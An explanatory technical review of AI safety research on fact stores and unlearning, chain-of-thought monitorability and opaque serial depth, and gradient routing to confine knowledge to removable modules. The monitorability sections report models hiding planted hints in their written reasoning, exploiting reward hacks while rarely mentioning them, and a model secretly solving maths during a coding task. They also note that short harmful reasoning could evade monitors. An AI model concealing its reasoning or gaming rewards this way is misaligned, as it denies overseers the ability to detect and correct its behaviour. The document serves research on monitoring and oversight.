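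The team first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to use lookups, then fine-tuned it on the authors with the returned values masked. To make it forget the ten authors, they deleted those authors' rows and left the weights unchanged. The model passed the test with a p-value of 0.31. The 382M model, which had used lookups from the start of pretraining, passed with 0.70. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the best of the methods that retrain an ordinary model to forget, also passed, with 0.14. But it damaged the model's other abilities, cutting a combined measure of usefulness from 0.60 to 0.45, whereas deleting rows did not reduce the LMLM's usefulness. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with Co-LMLM, which also passed.

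This is better evidence about the weights than the T-REx scores with the store switched off, because the second model provides the missing baseline. Exclusivity requires this kind of comparison under every way of asking. A p-value above 0.05 means only that this test, on 200 questions, didn't find a difference between the two models, not that they are the same. The tests also don't cover whether other phrasings or a short retraining could recover the deleted facts.

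TOFU is also close to the best case for the method. The authors it describes are fictional, so nothing about them could have reached the weights during pretraining. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark up all the questions and answers, and assumed that the database then held everything there was to know about these authors. A real customer's address might also appear in an email, a delivery note and a complaint, in a form the software doesn't recognise.

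The team's other evidence about the weights comes from the same fictional authors. The team fine-tuned two copies of the model, one with masking and one without, and tracked the loss on the returned values. The loss fell quickly without masking, which suggests memorisation, but stayed high with it. That is encouraging, but the model with masking is never trained on what to write inside a lookup, so it could give the right value a low probability there and a higher one in an ordinary sentence. The measurement also covers only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, whereas the T-REx results concern a full pretraining run, after which Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remained.

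### How a fact gets past the mask

The mask protects a mention of a fact only if the software marks that mention. When a mention is unmarked, like "eighteen bucks" in the customer review, the model has to predict the price unaided. With the earlier probabilities for the mug (0.01 unaided and 0.95 when the model can copy), one unmarked mention pushes the model towards memorising the price about as strongly as 20 marked mentions push it towards copying.

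To check how often their software misses facts, Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to review the opening parts of 25 Wikipedia articles. They found 723 facts, of which the software had missed 19, or 2.6%. That rate is low, but their Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries, so if the rate holds across the whole corpus, roughly six million mentions of facts went unmarked.

Most of these unmarked mentions probably leave little trace. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned facts poorly unless the facts appeared at least a few hundred times in training. A fact mentioned ten times in the corpus would on average have fewer than one unmarked mention. A fact mentioned 10,000 times would have about 260, which may be enough for a model to learn it, so the mask should work well for obscure facts and badly for famous ones. This estimate assumes that the software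 misses mentions of famous and obscure facts at the same rate, and that repeated mentions are similar. Researchers could test it by sorting the switched-off results by how often each fact appears in the training text.

Some mentions stay unmarked by design. A lookup has to come before the value, and the model can write one only if the text so far makes clear what to ask. In "At 18 dollars, the blue ceramic mug is a bargain", the price comes before the mug is named. Zhao and colleagues filter out lookups that the preceding text doesn't support, so this "18" would count in full toward the training loss.

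The requests can also carry information, since the model trains on them. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an LMLM writing about the footballer Ko Itakura looks up his position, his current team and the opponent in his debut. The answers are in the database, but to generate these requests the model must already have inferred that he is a sportsman, and deleting his rows wouldn't remove that information.

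Co-LMLM has a less obvious version of this problem. Its training questions are supposed to reveal nothing that comes later in the document, but some do. In one article, the botanist Arun Kumar Sharma becomes an assistant lecturer in 1948 and later a reader. For the first fact, the software wrote the question "What position did Arun Kumar Sharma hold before becoming a reader?" At that point in the article, the model's query can fully match the question only if the later promotion is already stored in the model's weights, so training pushes the model to store it there. About 2% of the 790 reviewed annotations had leaks of this kind.

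### How many facts the weights can hold

A model's size limits how much it can memorise, even if developers do nothing to prevent memorisation. Crespin and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a 382M model can hold about 764 million bits, or 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million rows in Zhao's database. Picking out one day in the last 200 years takes about 16 bits, so the model couldn't store a birthday for every row even if it stored nothing else. Many values take far fewer bits, such as a nationality that the person's name already suggests, but a model of this size still has to leave a lot out.

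Houliston and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They compare in-weight learning, where a model memorises facts, with in-tool learning, where it learns to look them up. A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise. With a lookup tool, a model of fixed size can recall any number of facts, because it only has to form the right request and copy the answer. KARLA, a practical example, learned 99 relations, such as population or place of birth, and could then use them for millions of subjects.

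The theorem explains why a small model benefits so much from a store, and why the models in the first table depend on theirs so heavily, but it doesn't imply that a model with a store will leave its own capacity unused. Small models may keep facts out of their weights partly because they have no room for them, and the LMLMs and Co-LMLMs tested with the store switched off all have fewer than 400 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would have room for about 37,000 bits per row of the same database. Lack of space would no longer limit how much of the database it memorised, so the separation would depend entirely on the mask, on how easily the model can copy, and on how few mentions the software misses.

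## How much reasoning passes through the written chain of thought?

A model doesn't have to use a fact store, because a large enough network can memorise the same facts. But the architecture limits how many reasoning steps a model can take before it writes a token, so a long enough calculation has to go through the text, whatever training rewards. How much this helps someone reading the text depends on how long a calculation must be before the model has to write part of it down.

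### Why a long calculation has to go through the text

If we start with 18 and repeatedly add the last digit of the current number, the first six totals are 26, 32, 34, 38, 46 and 52. The additions have to happen in order, because each total determines what to add next.

A Transformer can make several of these additions in one pass, since each layer builds on the one below. Suppose a model has enough layers for three. It can then get from 18 to 34 in one pass, but if it has to answer immediately, it can only guess the rest. If it writes "34" instead, that token enters the first layer on the next pass, and the model can use the same layers to get from 34 to 52.

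The number of steps a person would write down is a poor guide to how many a network needs. People add a column of eight numbers one at a time, which takes seven dependent steps. A network can do it in three by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of totals, then the last two totals. Even the puzzle above has a shortcut. The last digits repeat in the order 8, 6, 2, 4, so every four additions add 20. A model that had learned this pattern could give the total after 400 additions, 2,018, without working through them.

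Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next, where written tokens count as readable. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding up n numbers takes log₂ n operations in a row. To allow for shortcuts, the definition takes the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the network. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the team calculates upper bounds. For the largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

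11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662 operations, against 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations. These are elementary operations such as multiplying two numbers, and a single step of reasoning may take hundreds of them. The bound rules out longer hidden calculations, but it doesn't show that a model can make good use of all that depth.

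But small increases in depth may matter a lot. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares Transformers of fixed depth with ones whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, a fixed number of layers can't determine whether two points in an arbitrarily large network are connected, a problem that underlies many kinds of multi-step reasoning. Logarithmic growth is enough to solve it, and adds only a constant number of layers each time the input length doubles.

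### How recurrent depth loosens the limit

A designer can add depth without adding weights by running some layers more than once before the model writes each token. This is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped Transformer. If the model in the puzzle ran all its layers twice, it could get from 18 to 52 without writing anything in between. Designers usually loop only part of the network. For example, a 48-layer model that runs a 12-layer block three times has the depth of 72 layers but the weights of 48.

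Looping alone doesn't remove the written reasoning. Each token the model writes still starts a new pass, but the model can do more computation between tokens. A fixed number of loops raises the limit on that computation by a fixed factor.

Some other designs make this depth much greater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth of an ordinary Transformer as proportional to L · (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of each activation vector. If the network instead has recurrent blocks that pass their activations from each token to the next, the depth becomes proportional to (L + T) · log D. For 50 layers, 131,072 tokens and vectors of length 8,192, these expressions come to about 1,500 and 1.7 million. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final activations back to the first layer instead of writing a token. If people can't interpret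 those activations, each hidden thought adds another full pass through the network to the depth. Redwood Research has proposed a different measure of hidden depth, meant to distinguish today's designs, even when greatly scaled up, from designs that carry unreadable activations through an entire text.

### Testing whether the text does the work

The depth argument is about what reasoning has to pass through the text. To find out what actually does, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a customer orders six mugs at $18 each, with 10% off and $5 for delivery. The assistant writes that the mugs cost $108, that the discount reduces this to $97.20, and that delivery makes the total $102.20.

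- A researcher can cut the reasoning off after "108" and ask for the total. If the assistant still gives 102.20, it didn't need the rest.
- Changing 108 to 118 and letting the assistant continue tests for use. An assistant that works from the text should arrive at 111.20.
- Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots keeps the extra passes but removes the content. Dots allow more work in parallel, but they can't return an intermediate total to the first layer.

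In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran all three tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Writing out reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three of the other sets. Dots didn't improve accuracy. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) later got small models to benefit from dots, but only with specially designed training and on problems that split into parallel parts.

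Another test checks whether the written reasoning mentions a hint planted in the prompt. The researcher asks a question with and without the hint, which points to a particular answer, and selects the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint evidently affected those answers, so a complete account of the reasoning would mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the pattern.

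Those models had little training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two models trained to reason. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

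The same team trained models in settings with a planted flaw, called a reward hack, that let them earn reward without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

These results are compatible with the depth argument, because copying a hinted answer takes almost no work, even when the question is hard. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made this point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and included hints that gave the answer only after a calculation. The models then had to write the calculation out. Dhoot found the same effect in eleven models, which readily followed simple hints but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required real computation. The low rates in Chen's study therefore show how much a model may leave out when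 it doesn't need to write it down, but not that it can hide a long calculation.

### An intermediate step inside the network

When a model answers without writing any reasoning, it may have memorised the answer or worked it out internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which internal features Claude 3.5 Haiku used to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin", although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used an intermediate step that it never wrote. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped this step, so both reasoning and association contributed to the answer.

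The team also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, but the network hadn't used it.

### What models can do with reasoning switched off

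The most direct way to test whether a model needs its written chain of thought is to make it answer immediately, preferably with a single number so that it can't write out its reasoning in the answer. To compare models, researchers often estimate a time horizon. They record how long people take to solve each problem, then find the human solution time at which the model succeeds on half the problems.

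In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI examined what raises no-CoT capability and what raises CoT controllability. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as writing it all in lower case. Neither measures monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify what a model is doing or why. The study covered four influences on a model and found that the two measures depended on different ones.

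| Influence | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without text |
| Architecture | some changes improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | can increase control over the text |
| Model-generated training data | can increase control over the text |

The pretraining result is what one would expect from the loss. Suppose a training document reads "six mugs at 18 dollars each come to 108 dollars" with no working shown. To give "108" a high probability, the model has to do the multiplication within one forward pass. Ordinary text contains many results without their working, so training on it rewards calculating without writing out the steps. As models get better at prediction, they should therefore do more hidden calculation, even if no developer intends it.

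If so, the recent trend matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on held-out text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The models differ in many other ways, so a correlation between perplexity and no-CoT capability doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining alone. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity and no-CoT capability relate in its models, as OpenAI has done.

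The reinforcement learning result is more surprising. When OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* in March 2026, more post-training was associated with less control. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control.

Developers have long suspected that grading the reasoning text during training would teach models to leave things out of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence for this from the safety card of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its released models, that graded the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run where training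 had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the grading is the likely cause.

### The fall in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the usual monitoring arrangement, which the AI Security Institute describes, one advanced model reviews another's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI tested how well this works with tasks from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. In some tasks, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In others, it must identify which steps the model took, or whether the result has some property, such as being a reward hack.

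The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text.

Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often omitted evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two tests, one of destructive actions and one in which the researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. In the health test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought justified them with reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Turpin and colleagues had found a similar pattern three years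 earlier.

A monitor given only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests, this was because Astra was more open, citing the added information more often in its final answers. But a monitor that was also given the reasoning still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so the clearer answers didn't make up for what the reasoning lacked.

The card also gives figures for the two abilities in OpenAI's November study. The UK AI Security Institute ran some of the tests itself.

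| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on competition mathematics with no written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |

The horizon grew more than eightfold in one generation. The institute warns that this figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But OpenAI also found in its own tests that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including ones that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers.

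GPT-5.5 Thinking had scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's test of control over the chain of thought. In one example, OpenAI asked three models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about something else in their reasoning. The two older models discussed the question anyway. Astra described a quiet room with sunlight on a desk and then gave the right answer. The question requires recall more than reasoning, so Astra could answer it with little help from the written text. Control weakened as the reasoning grew longer, both in the institute's tests and in earlier models.

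Astra also writes in a more compressed style. The institute could generally follow it, but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear. This matters for the depth argument, which assumes that people can read the model's reasoning at each written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose testing that assumption by checking whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from the text alone. If they can't, the hidden calculation is longer than the layer count suggests.

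### What the press reported and what OpenAI has said about the architecture

About two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked it to a technique that improves performance but leaves less of the model's thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, identified the technique as recurrent depth in part of the network. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which explains the commercial appeal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

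OpenAI has disclosed much less than these accounts might suggest. According to Kahn, its researchers said they had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible, and Pachocki promised more details later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the most specific statement, in which Pachocki says that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers looping a tiny change and points to the open model Nanbeige 4.2, whose developers found that two passes worked best and further passes barely helped.

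In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its text. It doesn't rule out that these changes contributed to the jump in no-CoT capability, which would fit its November study. If Pachocki's figure is right, added depth alone probably doesn't explain an eightfold longer horizon, unless many of the problems needed only slightly more depth than Sol had. Better pretraining or contaminated test problems could explain much of the increase. Without knowing which layers repeat and how often, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

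OpenAI hasn't fully explained the rise in control either. Control grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and no-CoT capability rose alongside it. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, which would rule out the cause Google identified in its small run.

### Hard tasks still seem to need the text

OpenAI's results also support the original argument for monitoring. To look for hidden codes, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job. The problems took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw the full record detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely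 limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

This is good evidence that Astra can't do long calculations of this kind without the monitor detecting them. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of reasoning, because the monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to distinguish from programming. A model planning harm could write down only steps that also serve an innocent purpose, and keep the harmful part of its reasoning short enough that it doesn't need to be written. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this possibility.

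The boundary between tasks that need written reasoning and tasks that don't also shifts from one model to the next. Without written reasoning, a competition mathematics problem that takes a person 20 minutes would have been well beyond Sol, but it is within Astra's estimated horizon. Mathematics horizons don't translate directly into other work, so nobody knows which harmful tasks Astra can now do without written reasoning too. OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it released Astra because, in its wider tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

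For tasks below the boundary, the text can still be informative if training encourages it. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor (by compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents). In models with undamaged reasoning, it made the text more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses more accurately. But the method can't make the text necessary for these tasks, so a developer who relies on it has to keep checking that later training doesn't undo the improvement.

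## Can training confine knowledge to a removable module?

Designers have to use training to confine knowledge of virology to a removable module, because the module and the shared weights can both contribute to predictions about viruses, and either can store what the model learns. Long calculations are different, since a network's limited depth forces the model to work through them in its written text.

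An alternative to a removable module is to leave the dangerous subject out of the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering reduced the above-chance part of the models' score on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. But a filtered model can't help a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge, and any harmful text the classifier misses still trains the whole network. Developers hope a removable module will avoid both problems.

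### Choosing which weights a text can change

Training works out gradients backwards from the loss, through every connection by which a weight affects the prediction. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a number that depends on the text:

G(v) = Σ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v.

Here v is a value inside the network, the sum covers every value u that depends directly on v, and G is the gradient signal that reaches each value. The designer chooses each α, and setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training. An α of 0 stops the signal through that connection, so a weight that affects the prediction only through it doesn't change. The prediction itself stays the same because α applies only during the backward pass.

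Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which gradients for the word "California" could pass only through the first number of each activation vector in layers 6 to 18. They routed no other words, but after training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", an example of absorption.

The team then used routing to remove a subject from a 28-million-parameter model. They trained the model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and routed words from that fifth to extra neurons that they later deleted. When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, even after that retraining. But the model also became worse at the other stories, and routing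 more text made it worse still.

A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, shows how serious that damage can be. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage extended beyond biology. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two biology documents to try to restore what it had lost about biology. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement barely changed the biology figure (0.17), so the effect wasn't limited to those words. This is evidence of separation, but training on only two documents is a weak test of whether the knowledge can be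 recovered.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Memorization Sinks* why deletion can do so much harm. They used masks to send repeated passages to "memorisation" neurons and all other text to "general" neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before they removed anything, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated passages. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because both groups had been active throughout training and the general neurons had come to depend on the others. They proved that this can happen even in a simple network with two linear layers.

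### Three rules for three kinds of text

Selective gradient masking, the stricter method from Shilov and colleagues, includes a rule to prevent this dependence. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject. In a model built so that its biology knowledge could be removed, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The next step depends on how the text is labeled.

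| Text | While the model predicts | When training updates the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | the whole network runs | only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as general | the reserved weights are zero | only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | the whole network runs | all the weights change |

The first rule keeps known biology out of the shared weights. The shared weights still help to predict the biology text, so the reserved part doesn't have to learn English grammar. The second rule trains the shared weights to work without the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues applied it to only a tenth of the non-biology text in this experiment. The third rule covers all text whose label is uncertain. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero in the public version and leaves them unchanged in the laboratory's version.

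Unlabelled biology text can update all the weights, so the method relies on absorption to limit what the shared weights learn. Suppose the next word in an unlabelled news story about flu is "antiviral". Without a trained module, the model might give that word a probability of 0.05, so the gradient on its score would have a size of 0.95. If the module raises the probability to 0.7, the gradient shrinks to 0.3. The shared weights then learn less from the word, though they still learn something. Early in training, before the module has learned any virology, absorption doesn't limit what they learn.

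Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model that had learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They measured the gradients from new text with no masks in place. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients on the reserved weights than on the others. But on the other weights, the gradients from Spanish and English were nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish ended up there. The team suggests that the direction of the gradients also matters. There is therefore stronger evidence that absorption happens than for how it works, and Roland and colleagues also list their own absorption-based explanation as untested.

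### How much gets through when labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues also used the bilingual model to measure leakage. Its training text was short children's stories in English and their Spanish translations, so the team knew the correct label for every story and could withhold any number of them.

1. Train a 64-million-parameter model with masking, but leave 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Then set the reserved weights to zero and measure the loss on Spanish.
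2. Train a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and measure the loss on Spanish for each.
3. Find the amount of Spanish that gives an ordinary model the same loss as the masked one. It was 965,000 tokens.

The leakage is then

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

The rest of the model learned as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first. With filtering, it is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. For this model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the team withheld up to 40% of the labels.

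The 0.7% is a ratio of tokens, and the shared weights may have kept a larger share of the model's knowledge of Spanish, because the first million tokens of a language teach a model far more than the hundredth million do. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but the larger models also trained on more text. If the amount of unlabelled Spanish grows eightfold, leakage has to fall to an eighth of its original value to keep the equivalent number of tokens the same.

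Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, because so many of its words are different. Even so, masking made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The test on Wikipedia is more realistic, because its labels come from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and many articles on other subjects contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from articles labelled as biology. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

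For any given loss on general subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it performed between the two. It had apparently learned some medicine from articles that the strict filter removed, while retaining less of the biology in them than the weakly filtered model did. Masking also slightly raised the loss on general subjects, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

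A high loss on biology can also be a sign of damage. For example, a few words with enormous losses might raise the average while the model still predicts the others well. The team checked the losses word by word and found a moderate rise across many words.

They also tested how quickly the biology knowledge came back by fine-tuning every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. For comparison, they included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the target subject.

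| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are the important comparison for judging exclusivity. By this test, the masked model's shared weights had kept little or no more biology than those of a model never trained on articles with that label. The 25-step lead over the weak filter means little. The masked model was somewhat worse in general, and when the team compared it with filtered models stopped early to compensate, the later part of its recovery looked like the weak filter's.

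The quick recovery of knowledge after RMU is typical of methods that try to remove it after training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested a range of such methods on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters and found none that was both selective and durable.

### Several modules in one model

A company may want one model with many combinations of abilities, which is the purpose of gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland and colleagues used for their virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp modules. Each layer has one large shared feed-forward block and a small block for each subject. The output is

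h_out = E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …,

where h is the incoming vector, E₀ is the shared block, E₁ and the rest are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Each batch of virology text passes through the shared block and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the rest of the network with a probability the designer sets. In the 800-million-parameter model this probability was 0.5, so half the labelled virology batches also trained the shared weights. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but weakens the separation. On general text, a randomly chosen module sometimes runs and is updated too, so that the shared block learns to work with modules on or off.

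Roland and colleagues score the result by how far through its training an ordinary model of the same size reaches the same loss. If it gets there 60% of the way through, the score is 0.60. A good module gives a score near 1 when it is on and a low score when it is off. Even with perfect separation, the score with the module off wouldn't be zero, because most of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is general English. In a small trial with synthetic stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with its deadline module off scored 0.61.

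For the realistic subjects, GRAM closely matched separate filtered models in both what it kept and what it lost, using one training run instead of five. The modules seem to hold what the shared weights lack. When the team gradually raised a module's output from zero to full strength, the missing ability returned to its ordinary level and general performance didn't change.

If the labels are complete, a developer can get the same result more simply by training the shared weights without the four subjects, freezing them, and then training a small set of added weights on each subject. Roland and colleagues tested this, and it did about as well as GRAM, since the frozen weights can't learn any virology. GRAM was better when several modules were on at once. Its virology score stayed the same with all four on, while the separately trained additions interfered with one another. This matters to a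 company with many kinds of customer, since four modules allow 16 combinations.

GRAM's other advantage appeared when the team withheld half the labels. Unlabelled text passed through the whole network, including every module, and updated all of it. With its modules off, GRAM then scored 0.60 on the forbidden subjects, while filtering and the frozen model both scored 0.85 (lower is better). Filtering and freezing treat an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the shared weights learn from it in full. In GRAM, the virology module is also active and apparently does much of the learning. This is the best reason for a designer who doubts the labels to use routing.

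GRAM matched filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods' scores on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Two features of the measurement make this trend look better than it is. Each score compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size, so a large model with its virology module off can score lower than a small one and still be better at virology. The recovery test also used the same half-million tokens at every size, which is a smaller fraction of the training data for larger models. Each model had only one run at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and at 5 billion GRAM's score for the virology it was meant to keep was oddly high, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings.

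### Letting other text clear the shared weights

Masking requires someone to decide in advance which subjects are sensitive. It can't help a publisher who wants one article removed next year, because nobody would build a module for each of several million articles. Ghosal and colleagues found a method that lets the shared weights learn from everything and relies on later training to erase what only one source supports.

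Memorization sinks rely on the same forgetting that makes models lose passages they have seen only a few times. When a model trains on a page, its shared neurons learn something from it, but updates from other pages then interfere. A sink is a group of neurons that is active for one source and off for nearly all the others, so little interferes with what it has learned. The next time the model trains on the page, the sink already predicts part of it, which leaves less for the shared neurons to learn.

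In an invented example, the model needs a total strength of 1 to predict the price of the mug with certainty. At each reading, the sink and the shared neurons each gain a quarter of the missing strength. Between readings, other text erases half of the shared neurons' strength.

| Readings of the catalogue page | In the sink | In the shared neurons, after interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
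| 2 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

The shared neurons learn the price at first, then lose it as the sink comes to store it. If many other pages also gave the price, training on them would keep restoring it in the shared neurons. The method therefore sorts information by how many sources support it, without anyone labelling facts.

In the 2025 experiments on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, ordinary training made the loss on repeated stories about 200 times lower than on similar new ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of that gap. The models still did as well on new text as ordinarily trained models, which masking alone hadn't achieved.

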